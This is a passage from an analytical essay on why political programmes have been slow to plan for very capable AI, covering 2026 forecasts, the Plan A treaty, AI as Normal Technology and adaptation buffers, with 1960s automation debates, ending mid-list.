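# Why political programmes have been slow to plan for very capable AI arriving soon

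## What it means for a political programme to assume very capable AI soon

Many of the researchers and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) expect systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work within years. Few party programmes, government budgets or ideologies are based on that expectation. By late 2026 AI had become an election issue in the United States, but politicians can discuss a technology often without changing their plans because of it.

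Governments have climate targets for 2050, and economists project the size of China's economy thirty years out. Such documents hardly mention AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, which is a strange omission to anyone who thinks it likely to arrive within two or three decades. Even if the chance by mid-century were only one in five, a planner writing about 2050 should still discuss it, because such a system would upset most forecasts of growth, employment and military power.

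There are several possible explanations. Economists and officials may not follow the field, or they may follow it but think no plan for a world with very capable AI would be useful, and so plan for a world without it. Academic economics rewards measured effects, and nobody can measure the effect of something that has not happened. Climate ministries can cite an intergovernmental panel, but AI forecasters have no body of that standing to support them. The planners may also be right. Computer scientists themselves disagree about the prospect, people who work on AI have reasons to overrate it, and fusion power does not dominate budget debates either. A professor of economics and self-described "doomer", commenting on the LessWrong post *four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future ai*, attributed the problem to an unspoken assumption among colleagues that AI will always remain a normal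 technology, a tool in people's hands. We have to use the cases to judge between these explanations.

### Terms

A political project is an organised attempt to gain or use public power for a programme. Parties, governments, movements and factions inside parties all have such projects. An ideology is the set of beliefs behind a programme about how society works and ought to work, from which people derive positions on issues as different as taxes, schools and war. A party can rewrite its programme at one conference, but its ideology changes more slowly. Most modern ideologies developed in economies where human labour was scarce enough for workers to bargain with it.

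Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though forecasters define it in different ways. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people in nearly every field. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, and means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. AGI might not be transformative at first, since firms could take years to adopt it, and a narrower system might transform the economy before AGI exists. Below, "very capable AI" means any AI that can do most intellectual work at or above expert level.

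A timeline is a belief about when a defined level of AI will arrive. It is best stated as probabilities, such as a 30% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040, along with a description of what the AI would be able to do. "AGI by 2030" is a poor timeline because it gives no probability and doesn't define AGI.

### Four degrees of incorporation

Political programmes can account for AI to different degrees. In an invented example, a party proposes raising the retirement age from 65 to 68 by 2050 to repair a pension system in which today's workers pay for today's pensioners.

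1. The party leaves AI out. Its actuaries project births, wages and life expectancy to 2070, assume that output per worker will grow as it has in recent decades, and find that 68 closes the gap.
2. The party treats AI as an ordinary industry. It promises grants for data centres and training in schools. The actuaries may add a fifth of a percentage point to yearly growth, and perhaps 67 is now enough. The reform keeps its shape.
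3. The party treats AI as a separate issue. Its manifesto has a chapter on AI with safety tests, a new regulator and rules on faked videos, and the chapter may be a stern one. Thirty pages later the pension reform still rests on the actuaries' old projection.
4. The party revises its other policies because of AI. It starts from a stated chance that AI will do most intellectual work by 2035 and asks how the pension system would fare. Contributions come out of wages, so if wages shrink as a share of national income the system can run short of money while the country grows richer. The party therefore moves part of the funding onto profits, or gives the pension fund a stake in companies, and it makes the higher retirement age depend on a review in 2031.

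At the fourth degree, very capable AI is a premise on which the programme's other policies depend. A reader can test for this by removing the belief about AI and seeing which policies outside the AI chapter would have to change. If none would, AI is a separate issue for that party, however alarming the chapter is. A party can adopt the premise without being certain of it, and the review clause of 2031 would make sense at a probability of 20%. Parties with the same timeline can still want opposite policies, and parties with different timelines have further reasons to differ.

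The first degree is the hardest to interpret, because a party that has never thought about AGI can publish the same pension reform as one that has studied the forecasts and rejected them. Telling the two apart requires some record of what the party considered, and such records are rare.

### How far AI had come by the end of 2026

One common measure of AI progress is the length of software task an AI can complete with a given reliability, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, publishes the best-known measurements. On 8 May 2026 it put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours for 80% reliability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The highest result had been 1.5 hours on 20 April, when the institute began asking experts to predict the highest result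 at the end of the year. Their median prediction was 3.4 hours, so most of the gain they expected came before the survey closed.

Forecasting public events is closer to the work of government planners. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth in the forecasting tournament, which had hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

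METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, moved opinion more than any other evidence. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up its research. They found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved on a composite of benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a figure that appears in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it, as of October 2026, to AI. Staff with access to the best internal model also reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, but that number comes from informal polls and interviews and deserves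 much less weight.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this drawback in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details would help other developers go faster, and added that the size of the speed-up was hard to determine. Anthropic had nonetheless told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the fastest earlier pace, plausibly due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) judges from METR's findings that the company had already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

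The latest news is harder to assess. In early December, the newsletter writer Zvi described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *AI #197* as the newest frontier model, more intelligent but in many ways less useful. A week earlier, Zvi had reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, but a newsletter is weak evidence for such a major claim.

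### What forecasters expected, and of what

Three groups show the spread of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its estimates several times a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) appeared in April, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the group's newest figures. Metaculus, a website, pools the estimates of about 1,800 forecasters on its AGI questions. Readings of its pages during 2026 differ by up to two years, so the table gives ranges.

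| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists: a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if it happens, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
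| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | A company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | Medians of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
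| Metaculus, 2026 | First "weakly general" AI, by a set of tests | 2027 or 2028 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | First general AI, by harder tests | Late 2030 to late 2032 |

These are forecasts of different events. A company could replace its programmers with AI years before any system outdid lawyers, accountants and editors at an affordable price. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Metaculus's conditions for the first general AI include assembling a complicated model car, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's definition doesn't involve robots. The institute's panel also gave different odds for different events. Its experts gave on average a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society would rank with agriculture's or higher. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% puts their chance of AGI by 2039 nearer 20%, though multiplying medians gives only a rough figure.

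Differing definitions explain only part of the gap between the forecasts. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks is close to the institute's AGI, so a 35–65% chance before 2028 and a chance of about 20% by 2039 reflect a real disagreement. Timing may account for some of it, since the panel answered six months before METR's findings, which Lifland and colleagues called the largest single influence on their new forecast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer, 1.7 times the historical pace. Because their forecast moved so far on one heavily redacted assessment, it may move back. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but still put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

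The AI Futures estimates also depend on a political assumption. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) specifies that its estimates assume development as fast as is technically feasible, and the November estimates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A government that uses these dates in its plans therefore also has to guess what it and other governments will do.

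Recent experience favours the people with shorter timelines. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, experts somewhat less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. But 18 months of benchmarks and products is a short test for claims about the 2030s. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and none looked especially reliable.

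### What would count as slow

A programme may lag behind the evidence, but it should be judged by what its writers could have known at the time, so silence about very capable AI means less in a 2019 manifesto than in a 2026 one. There is some sign that public attention lags too. When Lifland and colleagues graded *AI 2027* in August, they found that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, while their survey measure of how much weight people give AI among other issues had not changed. They counted this as their largest error, and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey. Parties also have an excuse, because a party that writes a manifesto every four or five years cannot keep up with changes in the forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved by more than a year between two updates three months apart.

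Saying that parties are late on AI compared with other issues is a milder criticism. They are slow to take on most new problems. If they took decades to build climate change into their budgets and transport plans, a few years of delay on AI would be ordinary and need no explanation specific to AI.

The most telling test of a programme is whether it matches what the politicians behind it say they believe. A minister who expects AGI within five years but signs a ten-year budget with unchanged assumptions about wages has not acted on that belief, even if the forecast proves wrong. The test works only for politicians who have stated a timeline, so it covers fewer programmes.

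I chose the cases to allow these comparisons. The earliest begin in 1964, when Americans already feared imminent automation, and show how politicians behaved when that premise was available but machines were far weaker. Parliamentary speeches and manifestos allow a comparison across many countries, and official budget forecasts matter because forecasters have to express any assumption about AI as a number. The American left and right differ in ideology but share a country and a set of companies, while the European Union and China add other systems of government. Campaigners on AI risk already expect very capable AI soon, so their turn to mass politics shows what happens when disbelief is not the obstacle. The United States elections of November 2026 put AI before voters. The selection leans towards the United States and places where somebody did take up AI, so it is a poor guide to how common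 each degree of incorporation is worldwide.

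## Three policy programmes built on three different dates

Parties seldom say when they expect very capable AI, so their programmes reveal little about how an expected date shapes policy. Writers outside party politics have been more explicit. In July 2026 the *AI 2027* forecasters published a plan for a world on course for superintelligence in 2030. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already set out policies for a world in which AI takes decades to change the economy. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed a way to prepare that doesn't depend on a date. None of them has to win an election or balance a budget, so their programmes can be clearer than a party manifesto.

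### Plan A, for superintelligence in 2030

Plan A is a story that runs year by year to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which announced the plan, describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments jointly delay it by ten years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan's authors think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to prepare.

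In Plan A, the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that once AIs take over AI research, the world could go from roughly normal to run by a superintelligence in a year or two, too fast for most governments to react. A government that slowed only its own companies would fear losing the lead to its rival, so the plan starts with a treaty that has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat.

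1. The two governments take joint control of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors at those sites can see that they go to licensed buyers.
2. The governments find the chips already in use. The largest data centres use a whole power station's output and are hard to hide, and sales records lead to most of the rest. The authors estimate that a search would find 98.5% of the chips.
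3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is running. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.
4. They pause the training of new models while they negotiate. Training then resumes under a ceiling on abilities, which both countries raise at the same time.

*A short summary of AI 2040* explains that leading companies would also have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but would keep the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. Each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, China in Canada and America in Mongolia. If the treaty collapsed, each would destroy its own machines rather than lose them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the write-up of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, puts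 the cost of the first verification hardware in the single-digit billions, and the added cost of each new data centre at 0.1–1%. Some of this equipment doesn't exist yet, and in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, the group asks for help with devices that would limit a data centre to running existing models.

The paper gives three main reasons for stopping at ten years. Arms treaties tend to break down, as the START agreements between the United States and Russia did after about three decades. A government that hid 1.5% of its chips might build a dangerous AI with them in somewhat more than ten years. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power that such an AI needs, so eventually a university's computers would be enough, and inspectors could no longer find every computer that powerful. The treaty therefore lets AI reach the level of the best human minds by the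 mid-2030s and holds it there. Billions of these AIs, under guard in sealed data centres, then work on making superintelligence safe.

By that time AIs can do most white-collar jobs. The American government pays everyone a citizen's dividend, which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for steep falls in prices. In the interview, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) also summarise, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Growth also becomes a security problem. If American output rose by 150% a year and Chinese output by 100%, the ratio between them would grow by a quarter each year and about ninefold in ten years. The treaty therefore confines AI-driven growth to zones that all sides monitor. No large economy has grown nearly this fast, and the size of the dividend depends on such growth.

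Plan A clearly reaches the fourth degree of incorporation, because its treaty and dividend would make no sense without the belief that superintelligence will arrive by about 2030. But people who share that belief can still reject it in favour of its main rival, Plan S, which is a complete stop. Plan A argues that a stop would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, but concedes that anyone who expects the treaty to last, and doubts that more capable AIs would help with safety, should prefer Plan S. A commenter on the announcement argued that a government that believed in superintelligence would take over the AI companies, while one that didn't would have no reason to make a deal with China.

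In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman raises a more specific objection to destroying computers on purpose, and I find it hard to answer. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive a first strike, so neither side has to hurry. Data centres that are easy to destroy would instead give each government a reason, in a false alarm, to seize or wreck them before the other did.

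*AI 2040* gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance, and predicts that the leading AI companies will oppose it. Although the plan depends on a date, *AI 2040* says little about what should happen if AI progresses more slowly than predicted. This is a large gap, and even the admiring *A short summary of AI 2040* complains about it.

### AI as normal technology, for change over decades

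The Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed most of the economy, but gradually and under human control. They offer this as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology.

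Their argument depends on the difference between inventing a method and using it. A laboratory may produce a much better model in months, but companies then have to build products around it, people have to change their habits, and organisations have to change their procedures. Sometimes the law has to change too. These steps limit how quickly AI comes into use, even if laboratories work much faster. Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when factory owners rebuilt their factories around production lines.

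Narayanan and Kapoor see the same delay in AI. In earlier work, they examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. When organisations did adopt complex models, the models sometimes performed poorly. A sepsis prediction tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals did well in internal tests but then missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help predict it. Generative AI has spread faster, but people use it less intensively than headlines suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

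People keep working in this future. When machines take over a task, its price falls, and workers move to tasks that machines don't yet do, including specifying what AIs should do and supervising them. The authors doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. To make this testable, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. An AI's win in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026 is evidence against that prediction, although one tournament with mixed questions doesn't settle it.

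Because its forecast might be wrong, "AI as Normal Technology" favours policies that would be useful either way. It argues that governments should not weigh policies by the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to base such estimates on and the estimates differ by orders of magnitude. It recommends resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Its proposals include more technical expertise in government, compulsory accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and support for a free press. It also supports competition and openly released models, though more cautiously, because these would make a superintelligence harder to control.

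The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* rejects nonproliferation, its term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licences to build models and bans on open weights. It argues that knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and costs are falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce such limits. The limits would also leave a few protected companies supplying everyone, and a flaw in one model could affect all the products that use it. The paper warns that governments that neglect resilience may later have to take the extraordinary measures they should avoid.

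Their economic advice would fit easily into an existing party programme. They want worker training, stronger safety nets, a more reliable electricity grid, and perhaps taxes on AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, summarise this advice as improving resilience and promoting the diffusion of AI. Pension actuaries could keep their old projections, in this case because the authors have considered the possibility that very capable AI will arrive soon and explained why they don't plan on it.

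### The dispute over speed

The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputed six claims: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that the speed of progress is strictly limited, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that people can control AI without aligning it (training it to act as they intend), that governments can give speculative risks a low priority, and that they needn't prepare for distant ones. The claim about slow spread matters most for when policies have to change.

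In the group's view, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, but the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may still lack a good sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly outside institutional channels. Another found that use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. The *AI 2027* scenario also requires only the AI companies, the government and the armed forces to adopt AI early. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models in research. If one of them built a superintelligence, it could help remove the obstacles to adoption everywhere else.

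The figures on doctors and lawyers are consistent with the figure on working hours. A doctor who consults a chatbot once a week counts fully towards the 76% but adds almost nothing to the hours. So these surveys show that AI can come into use within an institution, but not that it has changed how the institution works. The argument about AI companies is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone else acting quickly. METR later assessed Anthropic and attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI, which supports this argument.

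The two sides also disagree about why self-driving cars took so long to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor note that development took more than two decades because engineers could expand road tests only as fast as safety allowed. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. On this view, the delay came from AI needing far more examples than a person does, and that need may shrink. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move. A company with a faster-learning car would also still have to show that the car was safe.

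Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the comparison in a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, arguing that a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find and that people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding another. In an answer quoted in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they say they don't think self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove the outside obstacles to building and using powerful systems. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that success at self-improvement would make this more likely.

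The Asterisk article is a joint statement that members of both camps published in November 2025. It lists eleven points of agreement. One is that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and at lower cost. Another is that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. The camps therefore disagree about policy largely because they disagree about whether and how soon such systems will arrive. Some disagreement would remain even if they agreed on a date, because Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about governments and companies gaining too much power through control of AI.

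The policies they agreed on are modest. AI developers should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits. Governments should hire people who can follow the technology, and should watch for companies that secretly use AI to speed up their own research. Today's AIs shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. The signatories may no longer share one of their predictions. In 2025 they all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* authors only barely agreed. Lifland and colleagues were much less sure of that in the forecast they published a year later.

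### Adaptation buffers, for an unknown date

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner starts with an argument she hears from people who work on AI safety. They say that as AI improves at programming and science, it could help terrorists attack power grids or release new biological weapons. They think enough people would want to do this that governments should keep such AI out of their hands. Toner accepts that the danger could grow but considers restriction unrealistic and too authoritarian. She would rather make good use of what she calls adaptation buffers.

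The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes an adaptation buffer as the time between the first demonstration of an ability and its wide availability. Suppose a leading laboratory finds that its newest model can break into hospital computers. At first only a few companies can afford to run such a model, but two years later anyone can. In the meantime, hospitals and their software suppliers can use the same ability to find and repair the weaknesses. Preparation starts with an observable event, so nobody has to guess whether it will happen in 2027 or 2045.

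*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a more general case for this approach. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability that has spread to a given extent, whereas restrictions are meant to stop the ability from spreading. The two can work together, but restrictions become harder to maintain as more developers catch up, and they block useful applications along with harmful ones.

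A buffer helps only if it lasts longer than the repairs take. Hospitals replace equipment slowly, and a two-year warning is of little use to an organisation that needs five years. The problem would be worse on Plan A's default path, where AI goes from beating top experts to superintelligence in two months, because a new danger would appear before anyone had dealt with the last one. A buffer also doesn't help much if the danger is the AI itself rather than the people who use it, because the first copy could do the damage.

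Toner's proposal concerns misuse and doesn't cover most economic policy, but other policies could use the same method. The hypothetical pension reform in the previous section included a review in 2031. A government with no idea when very capable AI will arrive could instead hold the review when wages fall below a set share of national income.

### The policies side by side

The three programmes don't cover the same subjects. In the table, "inferred" marks a policy that isn't stated in a programme but seems to follow from its assumptions. A tick marks a policy that all three support.

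| Policy | Plan A | AI as Normal Technology | Adaptation buffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Inferred: study for a career loses much of its financial value by the mid-2030s | AI literacy and worker training | Inferred: train people to run defences, such as security engineers |
| Pensions | A citizen's dividend. Inferred: pensions funded from wages lose their base | Stronger safety nets. Inferred: keep ordinary wage projections | Inferred: review pensions when a measured change in wages occurs |
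| Immigration of skilled workers | Inferred: recruit urgently for AI safety and inspections, with less reason to plan for 2050 | Inferred: a long-term gain, since skilled people stay scarce | Inferred: admit specialists where defences are short of staff |
| Chip exports | Joint American and Chinese control, with sales only to licensed buyers | Opposes export controls | Inferred: useful only if they lengthen the buffer |
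| Liability law | Inferred: too late for the worst harms, so audits must come first | Clearer rules can speed adoption, but liability can also deter development | Inferred: make companies pay for weaknesses they fail to repair |
| Emergency powers | A pause in training, a ceiling on abilities, and destruction of computers if the treaty fails | Avoid them by investing in resilience early | Inferred: keep them narrow, since Toner seeks a less authoritarian approach |
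| ✓ Defences against AI-assisted attacks | Substantial defences against biological weapons, though prevention comes first | Better screening of biological orders and detection of software flaws | Build them before the ability spreads |
| ✓ Tracking what leading AIs can do | Open research and mutual inspection | Disclosure, accident reports and early warnings | Inferred: somebody has to notice when a buffer begins |

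The programmes conflict most directly over chip exports. Under Plan A, the United States and China would control chips together, whereas existing American policy is to deny them to China. Toner said in an interview with Wiblin that American officials had never agreed on the purpose of their controls. People planning around different dates might therefore back the same export rule for reasons that would later lead them to disagree.

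None of the first six policies in the table has the support of all three programmes. The programmes agree only on defences and monitoring, and a party could adopt both in a chapter on AI without changing its plans for schools or pensions. So a politician who waits for experts to agree can get as far as the third degree of incorporation, but going further requires taking a view on when very capable AI will arrive.

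### How the date affects a 30-year policy

Suppose a policy costs money now and pays equal benefits in each of the next 30 years. Let *h* be the chance that very capable AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived already, and assume that *h* never changes. The chance that AI has still not arrived after *t* years is then (1 − *h*)^*t*. Averaging this over the 30 years gives the expected share of benefit years that come before arrival:

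(1/30) × Σ (1 − *h*)^*t*, for *t* = 1 to 30

In the joint statement, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, four years from 2026. A 50% chance within four years requires (1 − *h*)^4 = 0.5, so *h* is about 0.159. The sum is then a little over five years, and the share is about 18%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives estimates that come to roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, 24 years away. For (1 − *h*)^24 to equal 0.6, the annual chance *h* must be about 0.021. The sum is then about 22 years and the share about 73%. Holding *h* constant is a simplification, but it fits this forecast quite well, since it implies a 79% chance by 2100, close to the expert's 80%.

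The result also depends on when the benefits come and how quickly AI affects them.

| Pattern of benefits | Share before arrival or effect: median four years away | Share before arrival or effect: 40% chance within 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal over 30 years | 18% | 73% |
| Only in years 1–10 | 44% | 89% |
| Only in years 21–30 | 1% | 58% |
| Equal over 30 years, if AI takes ten years after arrival to affect them | 50% | 87% |

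On the short timeline, a ten-year delay between AI's arrival and its effects raises the share from 18% to 50%. A planner could therefore accept Kokotajlo's date and still find much ordinary policy worthwhile, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly organisations change. Without that delay, a planner who gave the two forecasts equal weight would get about 45%, the average of 18% and 73%.

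The other 82% on the short timeline isn't waste. A bookkeeping course might lose its value once AI can keep the books, but a sea wall would still protect the same houses, and a new power line might become more useful because data centres need electricity. The share measures how much of the case for a policy falls in the period before very capable AI, when a planner can leave AI out of the calculation. For later years, the planner has to ask how AI would change the benefits. A retirement age that reaches 68 only in 2050 is especially exposed to this uncertainty, because most of the savings come late.

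## Earlier programmes built on imminent automation, 1964 to 2020

Politicians have had to judge claims about machine labour before. In January 1964, President Lyndon Johnson complained in his *Annual Message to the Congress* (1964) that unemployment stood at 5.5% although the economy was growing. Computers had begun to run assembly lines and do secretarial work, and McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes a growing "automation panic" in the press and among the public. On 9 March, Johnson's *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964) asked Congress for a national commission on automation. Two weeks later, a group of academics, trade unionists and activists wrote to him that new commissions and a war on poverty would not be enough.

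### The Triple Revolution

The group sent Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution* (Agger, Armstrong and colleagues, 1964). Its signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the publisher of *Scientific American* and a Detroit car worker. The three revolutions were nuclear weapons, the demand for human rights and "cybernation", their word for computers combined with self-regulating machines. They wrote mostly about cybernation, which they thought could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour.

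The signers argued that most people can buy things only because they have a job. When a machine replaces a worker, the worker spends less, factories sell less than they could make, and other workers lose their jobs too. Poverty then persists alongside idle factories, and producing more doesn't cure it. The signers therefore wanted the government to guarantee every individual and family an adequate income as a right, in place of unemployment insurance and relief. They didn't say how large the income should be or what the guarantee would cost.

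The memorandum's signers didn't give a date either. In their covering letter, they expected radical measures to become unavoidable "in the very near future", but in the memorandum they declined to describe the exact pace of change. They thought cybernation had visibly begun in 1960 and that its effects were already being felt, not three or four generations away.

The evidence was weaker than the signers believed. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, but the trend since 1947 was already about 3.2%, and productivity usually recovers after a recession, which those three years followed. The signers calculated that private industry, through its own efforts, had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. They expected no significant private job creation in the coming years if computers spread through services as many experts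 anticipated.

For the transition, Agger and colleagues proposed training 100,000 extra teachers a year, spending at least $2 billion a year on public works such as dams, and building up to a million cheap homes annually. They wanted planning agencies to encourage cybernation, and government licensing to control its speed. Two signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, objected in a footnote that machines would take most of the new conventional jobs, so this programme suited the old economy. Their objection had merit, because a government that did not expect cybernation could have adopted the same housing and public works, whereas the income guarantee followed from the premise of machine labour.

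The White House replied that officials would give the memorandum "thoughtful consideration" and listed what Johnson was already doing. Life magazine (1964) called the signers "far-out thinkers".

### The commission's answer

Congress set up Johnson's commission that August. Its fourteen members included the head of the car workers' union, the president of Texas Instruments and the economist Robert Solow. The New York Review of Books noted that only two were economists and described the commission's task as exorcising the spectre of technological unemployment. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission agreed that technology was changing faster than before the war, but found no sharp break and expected none in the next decade. It blamed the high unemployment since 1953 on weak demand.

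The reasoning starts with simple accounting. If each worker produces more and more people want jobs, total output has to grow fast enough to employ everyone:

unemployment falls only if growth in output > growth in the labour force + growth in output per hour − the yearly fall in average hours worked

Between 1953 and 1960, output grew by 2.4% a year. The commission calculated that annual growth 0.4 percentage points higher would have kept unemployment from rising. After 1960, output grew by just over 4.5% a year, and by the end of 1965 unemployment had fallen from 5.6% to 4.1%.

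A large tax cut in early 1964 came close to testing whether automation had made unskilled workers unemployable. Ben Seligman, one of the memorandum's signers, had argued in Commentary's *Automation and the State* that even growth of 6% a year wasn't creating jobs for displaced, young and unskilled workers. If machines had made such people unemployable, extra spending should mainly have helped the educated. Instead, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress found that in 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, and only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The tax cut wasn't the only cause, because spending on the Vietnam war also raised demand, but either way employers still wanted unskilled workers.

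The commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers hire from the front. Training can move a person forward, but demand determines how far back employers hire. For people at the back, the commission wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, starting with 500,000 public jobs costing about $2 billion. It also recommended a guaranteed minimum family income and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which people below a set income receive money instead of paying tax. Proposals for such a tax ranged in cost from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year.

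The commission rejected the signers' diagnosis but came close to their main remedy. Its members wrote of income support, "Our concern here is for economic progress, not fear of technological change." A promise of a guaranteed income is therefore weak evidence that a party expects machines to replace workers.

The employment record supports the commission on the main dispute. Unemployment averaged 3.5% in 1969. The commission had published a projection that 88.7 million people would be in work by 1975, assuming 3% unemployment. A severe recession pushed unemployment to 8.5% that year, yet about 86 million people had jobs, even though the official count no longer included 14- and 15-year-olds. Private employers added about 13 million jobs between 1964 and 1975. Productivity growth, which the signers had expected to accelerate, slowed after 1973. In a 1980s study, the National Academies treated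 rapid adoption of new technology as essential for growth in American employment and wages.

Some of the policies remained under consideration after the alarm about automation faded. Richard Nixon proposed a Family Assistance Plan, which Viewpoint Magazine's *The Future Has Already Happened* compares to today's basic income proposals. The House passed the plan, but the Senate did not. Congress also funded public jobs in the 1970s, mainly in response to recession.

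### Automation as a demand of the left

Fifty years after the memorandum, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams put machine labour back at the centre of a left-wing programme. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), they cite estimates that 47–80% of existing jobs are likely to be automatable within two decades, or by about 2035. They don't assume that this would cause mass unemployment, because cheaper goods can raise sales and new industries can hire the people whom old ones dismiss. They give three conditions under which technology would leave more people without work:

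- demand grows too little when prices fall;
- skills go out of date faster than people can learn new ones;
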